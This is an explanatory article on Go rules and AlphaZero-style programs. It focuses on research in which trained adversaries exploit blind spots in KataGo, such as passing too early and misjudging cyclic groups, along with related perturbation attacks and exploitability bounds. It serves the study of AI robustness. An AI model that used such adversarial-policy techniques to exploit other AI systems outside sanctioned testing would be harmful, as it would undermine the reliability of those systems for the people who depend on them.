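# Where superhuman Go programs fail: unusual rules, ko fights, capturing races and life and death

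## Go, and how a superhuman program plays it

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of it than the opponent. It began in China more than 2,500 years ago. For years the best computer programs played at the level of a strong amateur, and specialists expected it to take at least another decade for one to match the top professionals. Then, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on the methods behind such programs, describes how much the result surprised researchers. AlphaGo's successors play better than any human, but they make mistakes in certain positions, some of them quite simple, that a beginner reads correctly. Understanding why requires knowing the rules of the game and, in outline, how the programs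 choose their moves.

### Liberties, capture and eyes

The standard board has 19 lines in each direction, and players place stones on the 361 points where the lines cross. Black moves first. Once placed, a stone never moves, and it leaves the board only by capture.

A player captures stones by filling their liberties, which are the empty points directly next to them along the lines; diagonals do not count. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

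A small position in the bottom left corner shows how a group becomes safe. Columns are lettered from the left and rows are numbered from the bottom. White has stones on B1, D1, A2, B2, C2 and D2, and Black's stones surround them from outside. White's only liberties are the empty points A1 and C1, and Black can fill neither. A black stone on A1 would have no liberty and would capture nothing, because White still has C1. Most rule sets forbid such a suicidal move, and where it is legal the stone is removed. If White adds a stone on C1, the group has only one liberty left and Black may play on A1. Enemy stones are captured first, so all seven white stones come off the board and the black stone then has liberties.

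Players call an enclosed empty point such as A1 an eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, but one eye is not enough. The six-stone group is also pass-alive, meaning Black could not capture it even if White passed on every turn for the rest of the game. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it do not all connect with one another, so the opponent can put some of them in atari and force the owner to fill the point to save them.

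Life and death is the question of whether a surrounded group can make two eyes or can be captured. The answer often depends on who moves first. If the group encloses three empty points in a row, its owner can play in the middle and have an eye on each side. If the opponent takes the middle point first, the group cannot make two eyes and is dead. Dead stones can stay on the board for the rest of the game, since neither player gains much by playing more moves there.

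### Ko, capturing races and seki

In a shape called a ko, two players could capture one stone from each other forever if the ko rule didn't ban immediate recapture. Suppose Black has stones on B3, C4 and C2, and White has stones on C3, D4, E3 and D2. The white stone on C3 has one liberty, D3. Black plays there and captures it. The new black stone's only liberty is now C3, and if White could play there at once, the board would return to exactly the earlier position.

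White therefore plays somewhere else first, ideally a ko threat, which is a move so dangerous that Black must answer it. After the answer, the board has changed and White may retake the ko. Black then needs a threat of his own. A ko fight can decide the fate of a large group through moves in unrelated parts of the board. Many Western and computer rule sets also apply a superko rule, which bans recreating any earlier board position.

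A capturing race (semeai, from the Japanese) arises when two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and neither can escape, so one must capture the other to live. In the simplest case, the number of liberties decides the race. With four liberties on each side, none of them shared, the player to move wins. With five against four, the group with five survives even if the other side starts. Shared liberties, eyes and kos complicate the count, but simple counting is enough for most races that beginners meet.

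Some races end in a standoff called seki. If two eyeless groups' only liberties are two that they share, a player who fills one puts his own group in atari, and the opponent can capture it by filling the other. So both players stay away and both groups live. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the end of a game. Black leads by 8.5 points and needs only to pass to win, but if Black plays on either of the two critical points in the corner, White takes the other, captures the stones there and wins by 25.5.

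### Ending a game and evening it out

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, which China uses, a player scores the points their stones occupy or surround. Japan and Korea use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and subtracts captured stones. The two methods nearly always produce the same winner. Human players normally stop once the borders are settled, agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches usually follow the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the final board without the players agreeing on dead stones.

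Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi, commonly 5.5, 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents a draw. Players of unequal strength use handicap stones, which are extra black stones placed on the board before White's first move. The usual maximum is nine. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

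### A network that learns from its own search

Nearly all strong programs today follow the pattern of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone. These programs combine a neural network with a search.

The network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, as an estimate of which moves are worth considering. The value output estimates the chance of winning. In most Go programs the network is convolutional, which means that each layer computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its near neighbours, using the same calculation all over the board. Information about a stone therefore spreads across the board layer by layer.

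The program uses those outputs to look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing each move by a formula that favours good average results so far, a high policy probability and few previous visits. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the averages of all the positions on the path. After a fixed number of rounds, the program normally plays the move that the search has visited most. The name comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing random games to the end, but the program described here uses the value output instead.

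A visit is one such examination of a position, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches. A program "without search" plays from the policy output. Suppose the policy gives 70 per cent to move A, 25 per cent to move B and a tenth of a per cent to move C. The first visits go to A. If the positions after A turn out badly, its average drops and B gets more visits. C may get no visit in the first hundred, even if it is the only move that saves the game. Search can correct the network, but it relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the position at the end of each line.

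The network starts with random weights and plays many games against itself, using the search to choose moves. From each recorded position, it learns to predict how the search distributed its visits among the moves and who eventually won. For the policy, training reduces −Σ π(m) log p(m), where π(m) is the share of visits that the search gave to move m, p(m) is the probability that the network gave it, and the sum runs over all moves. This quantity is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to predict the search's visit distribution without searching. A better network improves the next search, which then provides better training targets for the network.

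### KataGo

Researchers have studied KataGo more than any other program of this type. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, built it and publicly released its code and trained networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a 19-day training run on at most 28 graphics processors, with about 4.2 million games. Wu estimates that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, needed about fifty times as much computation. Volunteers have since contributed computing power to a much longer run. Wang and colleagues estimate that by 2022 the strongest network had received at least 15,881 processor-days of training.

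Much of the saving came from training the network to predict more than who wins. The result of a game is a single bit of information about a couple of hundred moves, and it doesn't show where on the board the loser went wrong. KataGo's network therefore also predicts the final score and the eventual owner of each point. If the network predicts that Black will own a corner and White ends up with it, the correction applies to that corner. In shorter test runs, Wu found that training without these two targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also uses the score prediction during play, since its search gives some weight to winning by more points.

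KataGo also receives facts about the board that AlphaZero had to learn. Its inputs mark stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, moves that the ko rule forbids, pass-alive areas, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. A ladder is a long chase in which the attacker answers every escape with another atari. In Wu's tests, removing these hand-made inputs and two small shortcuts for the end of the game slowed learning by a factor of about 1.55. However, no input distinguishes a group with four liberties from one with twelve, so the network has to work out the count itself in longer capturing races.

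A third difference is that KataGo trained on more varied games. Most programs of this family train on one board size under one set of rules. Wu had KataGo play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, with suicide sometimes legal and sometimes not, and with different versions of superko. Komi varied around 7 points, and in 5 per cent of games it varied far more widely. About 5 per cent of games gave Black extra moves at the start, and another 5 per cent branched early into odd openings. The network receives the rules and the komi as inputs and adapts its play to them. Wu thought most of this variety had little effect on ordinary strength, but he wanted KataGo to cope with the positions that amateurs bring to it for analysis, many of which would never arise between strong players. If a program with such broad training still has blind spots, programs with narrower training probably have them too.

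### How strong KataGo is

With the networks from the 2019 run limited to 1,600 positions per move, Wu rated the smallest, which had 6 blocks of layers, as a strong or top amateur, the 10-block network as a strong professional, and the 15- and 20-block networks as stronger than any human. The largest won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 playouts per move.

None of those games involved a person, so any comparison with professionals has to go through other programs. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison for a 40-block network, the strongest confidently rated one at the time of their main experiments in 2022. They used the Elo scale, on which a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points and 91 per cent for 400.

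They started from ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits per move had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, which puts it 400 points above the top human rating at the time, 3,845. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395, and the best network in Wu's 2019 paper was at least as strong. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against a comparable older KataGo network with 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Raising the visits from 1,600 to 80,000 adds another 834 points. Subtracting both gaps from 4,395 puts the 2022 network at roughly 2,738 without search. They derived the other figures from direct matches at higher settings.

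| Playouts per move, 2022 network | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No search | about 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | about 3,063 | among the top 500 in the world |
| 512 | about 4,500 | more than 600 points above the top-ranked player |

By this estimate, KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 playouts, which is very little search. This agrees fairly well with results from the online server KGS, where a slightly older network without search ranked near players from the European top 100. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues call the searchless network "competitive with top professionals", a stronger claim than their own calculation supports. Larger, 60-block networks already existed and may have been up to 150 points stronger, but they had played too few rated games to be sure.

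The individual numbers are uncertain, since twenty wins out of twenty are statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83 per cent, and the figure for 80,000 visits is an extrapolation. A more interesting weakness is the assumption that rating gaps add up, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by more. This is reasonable between ordinary opponents, and an error of one or two hundred rating points would not bring KataGo with search within human reach. But Wang and colleagues also trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and the assumption fails for those programs. One of them won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet lost to a member of the team who was a novice at Go. The novice won by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White.

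### Ordinary mistakes and generalisation gaps

Every Go program makes mistakes, because the game has around 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play. Even a program far above human level will still choose the second-best move in a complicated fight. Such an error is hard to spot because the position is difficult. A professional would probably err there too, and a somewhat stronger program would err a little less.

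A generalisation gap is a different sort of failure, in which a program that is strong elsewhere misjudges a kind of position because its training did not teach it a rule that covers it. The practical test is whether a much weaker human judges the position correctly. If an ordinary club player can see that a group is about to die, but a program that would easily beat that player rates the group as safe, the difficulty of Go cannot explain the error.

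The games that KataGo lost to its specially trained opponent easily pass this test. In one of them, a Go expert on Wang's team looked for the last moment when KataGo could have saved its doomed group and found straightforward moves that would have worked. The expert thought someone who had played for a few months or less might have found them. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances can stay high for many moves after the loss has become irreversible, according to the research project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

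The test is whether a player or program assesses the status of a group correctly. A correct move, or the survival of the stones, is weaker evidence of this than it seems. An early, weak KataGo network escaped some traps that caught its stronger successors, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it did not read them any better. When it was ahead, it made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

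The failure also has to recur across positions that share a feature, whatever the exact arrangement of stones, since any program can make a single mistake. Some cases are borderline. Wang and colleagues include a few extremely complicated openings among the known weaknesses of Go programs. In these openings, a player needs particular, unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu dealt with them by adding a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. The cause may well be the same, too little experience of a rare pattern, but a beginner would do no better, so by the test of the weaker human these are hard positions rather than gaps.

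## Why self-play leaves gaps, and how they are found

One would expect self-play to remove gaps of this kind, because the program's opponent is a copy of itself and either player can attack any weakness they share. If Black stumbles on a way to capture a group that White's network rates as safe, Black wins the game. Training then makes Black's moves more likely and lowers the estimate for White's position, and the next version defends the group in time. Wang and colleagues compare this to training image classifiers on images altered to fool them, which is a fairly effective defence.

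The expectation also has some theory behind it. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the result of perfect play, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in full.

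### What the two copies never play

The proofs concern idealised procedures such as fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds the best possible reply to everything the opponent has done so far. No program can find that reply in Go. The 2022 KataGo network learned from about 57 million games. At a couple of hundred moves per game, that is roughly ten billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible.

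The choice of those positions matters more than their number. Both players pick their moves with the same network, so a move the network rates as bad gets few visits, and the positions after it hardly ever arise. If both copies wrongly rate a certain shape of group as safe, the attacker won't try to surround it and the defender won't protect it. No game then ends with its capture, so training doesn't correct the mistake. KataGo's odd openings and handicap games widen the range of positions, but the two copies still choose nearly all the moves that follow.

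A network can also forget what it learned earlier in training. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained their own version of AlphaZero and found that it rated its win as certain on some nearly full boards where passing lost the game. Their best guess was that it had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten how they end. Search did not correct the error. The policy output gave passing so little probability that the search considered it only at the end of the game, and the value output then rated it as a win. In one case further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but passing had by then received so many visits that the program passed anyway.

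### When strength does not form a ranking

Self-play also assumes that the game is transitive, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes explicit. The paper scores a pairing of players v and w as φ(v, w) = P(v beats w) − 1/2, and calls a game transitive if every player has a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). The Elo scale is similar, but passes this difference through an S-shaped curve. In a transitive game, a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, so self-play improves steadily.

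In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if each player's score averages zero over all opponents, so that wins against some are offset by losses to others. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. This raises the question of how large the cyclic part of Go is among strong players.

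A rating list can't show whether a Go program has gaps. Someone who has only watched rock play paper would rank paper above rock and miss the cycle that scissors completes. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems clearly weaker could always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Go programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs of the same type.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture all the strategies for a game as a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in circles, and it narrows towards perfect play. This is reassuring for strong programs because it suggests there is less cycling at their level.

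Their proof that long cycles exist in Go is odd but simple. Each player spends the opening filling 180 points in his own half of the board. The order in which he fills them can spell out any of 180! messages, or about 1,000 bits, and he uses it to announce the number of his strategy. Both players then consult a fixed table that lists who must lose for each pair of numbers, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues place these terrible strategies well below good play.

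The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by sampling. For each of several games, they set up around 1,000 search programs with different depths and random seeds and played them against one another. The sets of strategies that beat one another in cycles were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top, though some remained even among the strongest players. But the researchers used a 3×3 board for Go, which is too small for most of what happens in a real game, and the sample contained no program trained to beat one particular opponent. They also warn that learning algorithms may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the current opponent, and that cycles may be a bigger problem for these algorithms than for humans.

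Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to a novice, which is an example of this on the full board. The spinning top may still be roughly the right shape, since perfect play by definition never loses. But a program can be far stronger than human professionals without being in the narrow part.

### Exploitability

The usual measure of how far a player is from being unbeatable is its exploitability, which is what it loses, compared with perfect play, against the opponent that suits it worst. For Go it can be written as

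E(π) = max over σ of W(σ, π) − 1/2

Here π is the player being tested, σ ranges over all possible opponents, and W(σ, π) is the probability that σ beats π when each takes Black in half of the games. The 1/2 is the fair value, the score two perfect players would each get.

Alternating the colours is necessary. With a half-point komi there are no draws, so under perfect play the same colour wins every game, and nobody knows which colour that is on the full board. If an adversary always played Black, its win rate under perfect play would be either 0 or 1, so a high win rate might in principle be no higher than perfect play would give it.

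Nobody can compute the maximum over all opponents in a game of this size. However, any single adversary is one of the opponents in that maximum, so the maximum is at least as large as its win rate. Subtracting 1/2 therefore gives a lower bound. Wang and colleagues report that their strongest adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. If it had each colour in half of the games, then

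E ≥ 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473

or 47.3 percentage points, with a sampling error of about one point. The largest possible value is 50. KataGo's developers later trained on positions from this attack, so the figure applies to the 2022 network and not automatically to its successors.

This number measures exploitability, which is not the same as weakness. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Wang and colleagues do this too, since anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer. Training their strongest adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train its victim. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent, already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo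 at 4,096 visits, with a safeguard against early passing switched on. They also required that some weaker player beat the adversary, which rules out the explanation that it is simply good at Go.

The bound is only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. If training fails to produce a successful adversary, the victim may be robust or the training may have been poor. In small games such as Leduc poker, where exploitability can be computed exactly, Timbers and colleagues' learned opponents achieved between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of the exact value. In chess, their method beat a network from early in its training but none from later on, although the chess program was weak by computer standards. They suspect that the adversary never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

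### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. They first freeze the victim's network so that it no longer changes. The victim is then part of the adversary's environment, and the task becomes an ordinary learning problem with one learner. The adversary can put any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, but it has no access to the numbers inside it. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass.

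The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers against the victim's 40, and needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position. It starts from random weights, which encourages it to explore strange play, whereas a copy of KataGo's network would have started with KataGo's misjudgements. But a random player loses practically every game against a strong one, and it is hard to learn from losses alone which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets help because the final score and the ownership of each point are informative even in a lost game.

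In self-play, a network learns from the moves of both players, but in victim-play the adversary learns only from its own. If it also learned from the victim's moves, it would learn to imitate the victim, including the victim's mistakes.

The search needs a larger change. On its own turns, the adversary chooses as in an ordinary tree search, taking the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

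where V(c) is the average result found after c so far, p(c) is the policy's probability for c, N and n(c) count the visits to the current position and to c, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. An ordinary search applies the same rule to the opponent with the signs reversed, so the opponent picks whatever is worst for the player who is searching. The adversary's search instead draws the opponent's reply at random from the victim's policy output.

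Suppose a trap wins if the victim answers at A and loses if the victim answers at B, and the victim's policy gives A 90 per cent. An ordinary search soon finds B, sends most of its later visits there and rejects the trap. The modified search gets A as the reply nine times in ten and values the trap at about 0.9. It can therefore recommend moves that would be awful against a good opponent if this victim answers them badly.

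The model is exact for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at every position where the victim is to move, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An early adversary that had trained only against searchless victims won 88 per cent of its games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the accurate model, and 15 per cent when it used the simpler one. The final adversary did so well with the simpler model that the accurate one couldn't improve on it at low visit counts, and at high counts the accurate one took too much computation to test. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own didn't help and may have hurt, which suggests that its success doesn't come from reading further ahead than its victim.

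A curriculum keeps the adversary from having to start against an opponent it has no hope of beating. KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could begin against a very early one, with 6 blocks and no search. Whenever it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a stronger network. After eleven networks it had reached the strongest one of 2022. The victim's search then grew from 2 visits to 4, 8 and eventually 131,072, and the adversary had to win three quarters of its games before each increase. Games in the late stages took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much, so the run used 14 per cent of the computation used to train the victim but less than 2 per cent as many games.

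Wang and colleagues ran the procedure twice. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. They blocked such passes and trained a second adversary, which learned to capture groups that form a loop. They also tested the second adversary, at different stages of its training, on different KataGo networks. An attack that worked on the 2022 network also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a very early network. An attack on the very early network did not carry over to the later ones. Stronger networks may therefore have acquired new gaps as well as lost old ones.

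### The same method against AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, including the search that draws on the opponent's policy. In the 2020 version of their work, the adversary learned to beat their AlphaZero Go program however much the program searched, though learning took considerably longer against more search. The adversary won by reaching the nearly full boards described above. AlphaZero would have won these games under human scoring.

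A later version of the study used a different AlphaZero replica, and Wang and colleagues quote its results.

| Study | Victim | Victim's search | Adversary's wins | Lower bound on exploitability, with colours split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbers and colleagues | AlphaZero replica | none | 90% | 40 points |
| Timbers and colleagues | AlphaZero replica | 800 visits | 65% | 15 points |
| Wang and colleagues | KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% | 50 points |
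| Wang and colleagues | KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 47.3 points |

The table does not establish that the replica is more robust than KataGo, because each bound depends on the adversary as well as the victim, and the two teams trained their adversaries differently. The replica's strength is also uncertain, because it is not public and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it played at a level between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman. Still, both teams succeeded against separately trained programs, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to KataGo's code.

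### Two added moves

An adversary has to steer the game towards the victim's weakness. Another method is to take a finished game and look for positions close to it that the program gets wrong. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* by adding one stone, or one black and one white stone, at points that don't matter.

To judge whether a stone mattered, they used a 40-block KataGo network with 800 visits as a referee. A move counted as meaningless if it changed the referee's estimated winning chance by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing, and if it lay inside territory that already belonged to one of the players, where humans can easily see that it is pointless. Adding the stones left the same player to move and kept the winning chances within 10 points of the original.

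An attack succeeded if the program under test was right about the original position but badly wrong about the altered one. In a value attack, it had to misjudge the winning chances by at least 50 points. In a policy attack, it had to choose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points, while its original choice was still good. The referee could make the same mistake, particularly when it used the same network as the program under test, so Lan and colleagues made it consider the best move from the original position.

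One game has about 600,000 such altered positions. The search worked backwards from the end of the game, using a quick check to discard more than 99 per cent of the candidates before passing the rest to the slow referee. It stopped at the first success, so the success rates measure the share of games with at least one bad position nearby. Most altered positions may be harmless.

Against KataGo without search, two added moves caused a value error in all 99 games and a losing move in 92 per cent of them. With 50 visits, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, they caused a value error in 11 games (58 per cent) and a losing move in 13 (68 per cent). The paper's claim of at least 58 per cent is based on this small sample and low search setting. The attack was already weakening at 50 visits, since with 25 visits the rates were 89 per cent for value errors and 100 per cent for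 losing moves.

In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. KataGo with 50 visits finds the move in the original game. With irrelevant stones added at B19 and P1, it instead plays at E11, which saves four of its own stones but lets the much larger white group live. The policy output now gives E1 so little probability that the search doesn't find out how good it is.

Lan and colleagues also asked three amateurs, from a solid club player to a strong 5-dan, to judge 100 of the examples. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They recognised every losing move by a program without search as a mistake, but only 70 per cent of those by programs with search. If a gap is an error that weaker humans can recognise, then some of the errors at 50 visits come from hard positions rather than gaps.

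Wang and colleagues object that the input is unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and here those moves include a pointless stone that KataGo would never have chosen to play. Its training contains little that resembles such a history. They add that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

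Lan and colleagues do not answer this directly, but they noticed that the networks rely too much on the last move. In the example above, even the network without search finds E1 if the last move in its input is White's nearby stone at E3. When they averaged the policy over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of the policy attack on KataGo without search fell from 84 to 58 per cent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent with two. The history therefore explains part of the effect, but it is unclear how much more it explains, because half of the average still came from the odd history.

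Whether the objection matters depends on how the program is used. In a match, KataGo won't reach a position by wasting a move. But wasted moves are common in the games that amateurs use it to analyse. The best move there depends on the stones, not the order in which they were played, unless a ko or superko rule applies. Lan and colleagues think that a program that has really learned Go should find a decent move in any legal position, as humans do. They concede that they can find positions where programs play badly but can't yet lead a program into them during a game.

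## Unusual rules and the end of the game

Wang and colleagues first trained an adversary that beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. Passing early can lose a won game because of how the rules score the final board.

Human players agree on which stones are dead before they count, so they need a way to settle disagreements. According to the online server KGS's *Supported Rule Sets*, players there who disagree under Chinese rules take back the passes and play the position out. Under Japanese rules, they have to accept the judgement of a neutral third player.

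A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a scoring rule that doesn't require anyone to judge which stones are dead. John Tromp and Bill Taylor give one on the web page *The game of Go*. An empty point "reaches" a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. Each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An optional amendment lets human players agree after two passes on which stones to remove. KataGo's matches don't use it, so two passes end the game and every stone on the board counts.

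### How two stray stones can decide a game

Suppose that on a 7×7 board, Black's stones fill column C, with columns A and B empty behind them. White's stones fill column D and also occupy E4, F4 and G4, dividing the right side into two corners of nine points each. Black also has a stone in the middle of each corner, on F2 and F6. Neither stone can make two eyes if White answers properly, so a club player would call both dead. White receives 6.5 points of komi.

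| Scoring | White | Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players remove dead stones, then count area | 10 stones + 18 points + 6.5 = 34.5 | 7 stones + 14 points = 21 | White wins by 13.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 10 stones + 6.5 = 16.5 | 9 stones + 14 points = 23 | Black wins by 6.5 |

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, every empty point in the two corners reaches both a white stone and a black one, so these 16 points count for neither player. Black also gets a point for each stray stone.

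White can easily avoid this by capturing the two stones before passing. Surrounding each stone takes four moves, but these moves don't lower White's score under area scoring, because a white stone counts the same as the empty white point it replaces. A contributor to the forum thread *Bug in KataGo 9x9* compares passing too early here to passing with a hole still in the border of one's territory, which would be just as fatal under human rules.

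KataGo's self-play and Wang and colleagues' experiments used a slightly modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which removes stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory before counting. Under KataGo's *Supported Go Rules*, an area is pass-alive territory if all the groups around it are pass-alive and at most one point in it isn't adjacent to them. An invader can't live there, because a living group would need two eyes that don't touch the surrounding stones.

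The modification doesn't help White in the example. If White passed on every turn, Black could build a living group in each corner, fill White's remaining liberties and capture all ten stones. White's group is not pass-alive, so the two black stones stay on the board.

### The pass attack

FAR AI, the research organisation behind the study, shows games of this kind on its web page *Pass attack*. The adversary builds a territory in one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves weak stones scattered over KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it follows its policy output and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no enemy stones, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the stray stones.

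The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 per cent) against the strongest network of 2022, which played without search. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train that network. The adversary is very bad at ordinary Go. FAR AI's *Human games* records that one of the researchers beat it by 314.5 points with White and 253.5 with Black, so it lost nearly the whole board.

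In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. Passing would have been reasonable if it had been that far ahead. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network misjudges these positions because they look so different from those in self-play. Neural networks in general can judge them, since near the end of the same games the adversary's small network predicted the final score with a typical error of less than two points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo.

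A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* offers a more specific explanation. In training, KataGo could safely pass with dead stones left inside its pass-alive territory. The adversary's positions look similar, but the groups around the stray stones aren't pass-alive. If this difference rarely decided games in self-play, the network had little chance to learn it.

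Even an opponent with no strategy can exploit the mistake. Wang and colleagues wrote a script that played random legal moves as close to the edge as possible and passed whenever that would win. Playing White, it won 45 per cent of its games against the 2022 network without search, though it usually needed the komi to win. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a script that played at random.

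A little search stops the attack. Two passes end the game, so a search that tries a pass and then the opponent's pass gets the true result from the rules instead of relying on the value output. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 87.8 per cent of its games to an adversary that simulated its search exactly. With 16 visits it lost 8 per cent, and from 32 visits on the adversary could not exploit it. KataGo reaches superhuman strength at around 128 visits, well above the number needed to stop the attack.

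An early abstract of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, claimed a win rate above 80 per cent against KataGo with near-superhuman search. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu, KataGo's creator, could reproduce the failure in the network alone, but not when it used even a tiny amount of search. The much lower figures in the final paper fit his finding better.

### Did KataGo lose on a technicality?

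Many Go players who looked at the published games objected that KataGo had won them. ThatSpysASpy, whose comment was then the top-voted one in a Reddit discussion, pointed out that players normally remove dead stones before counting, and assumed that KataGo had trained under human rules. Lan and colleagues object in their paper that players should usually capture dead stones before applying Tromp-Taylor scoring, and that the adversary loses by any realistic judgement.

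KataGo's training included rules that humans do not use. It varied the scoring method as well as the ko and suicide rules, so the program played some games by area scoring and others by territory scoring. A few rarer options changed the score or the way the game ended. Because the network receives the rules as input, it can learn to play the same position differently under each set.

The experiment's rules were at least as common in this mixture as any others. Wu estimated that they made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent counting variants that differ only in details such as the ko rule. Wang and colleagues set KataGo to play by these rules and switched off the features that make it more pleasant for human opponents, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over.

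Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later became one of the paper's authors, at first made a sharper objection in a Reddit thread about the study. He argued that KataGo had learned under rules that did not require it to capture stones in its pass-alive territory, but that the researchers had tested it under rules that did. Adam Gleave, one of the lead authors, replied that they had not changed the scoring. KataGo's territory in these games was not pass-alive, because the adversary could have captured the stones around it if KataGo had kept passing. Pelrine accepted this as strong evidence that the attack did more than exploit the rules. A critic on LessWrong also withdrew the objection after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

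A stronger objection from the LessWrong discussion is that the network is meant to suggest moves to a search, which catches this mistake almost at once. Training the network to avoid the mistake might use up capacity that would be more useful elsewhere, or make the program slower to pass in games against people.

The critics have shown that the attack is poor evidence about KataGo's grasp of life and death, because the stray stones really are dead and KataGo correctly treats them as dead. But the researchers have shown that the network without search misjudges the game it is playing, even though its input includes the rules. A beginner who knew those rules would capture the stones before passing, so this is a failure to generalise, though a few dozen visits of search correct it.

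### Forbidding early passes

To check that passing was the cause, Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to KataGo that lets it pass only when it has no legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The rule also bars it from playing inside that territory, because a program that can't pass might otherwise fill in its own safe areas until it lost them. KataGo already had code for identifying pass-alive areas.

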